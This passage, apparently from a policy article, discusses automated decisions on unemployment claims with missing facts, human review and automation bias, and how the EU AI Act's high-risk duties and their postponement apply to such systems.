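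One compromise would let the system close cases where the burden of proof favors the claimant and send the rest to a person. This protects those with the most to lose, but people who learned that unanswered questions led to automatic payment would exploit it. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud took about $100 billion, or 11 percent, of unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic. An agency could limit the compromise to small sums, or to cases where the employer failed to supply the missing fact.

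An official should make the final decision when the ruling would go against the claimant. Because people tend to defer to automated results (automation bias), requiring only the official's signature may add little. The official should see the unanswered questions before the proposed result, and should be able to reopen the inquiry without a supervisor's permission. This takes staff time, but only for claims still open after the questions have been asked and the deadline has passed, which should be a minority.

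### What the EU AI Act requires

Under the European Union's AI Act, systems are high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or if they help courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them, override their output and remain aware of automation bias. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. Some tools that only prepare a file for a human decision may not be classed as high-risk, unless they profile people.

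These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

The Act does not expressly require a system to withhold a ruling when facts are missing. The nearest duty is accuracy. In *The Measurement Gap in the Automation of EU Law*, Finck (2026) argues that this duty can have no practical meaning for courts until someone builds a benchmark of doctrinal legal reasoning, the interpretive core of legal work. Such a benchmark would also need to include cases with missing facts. Otherwise, a provider could show "appropriate accuracy" with a system that rules on every case, even when facts are missing.
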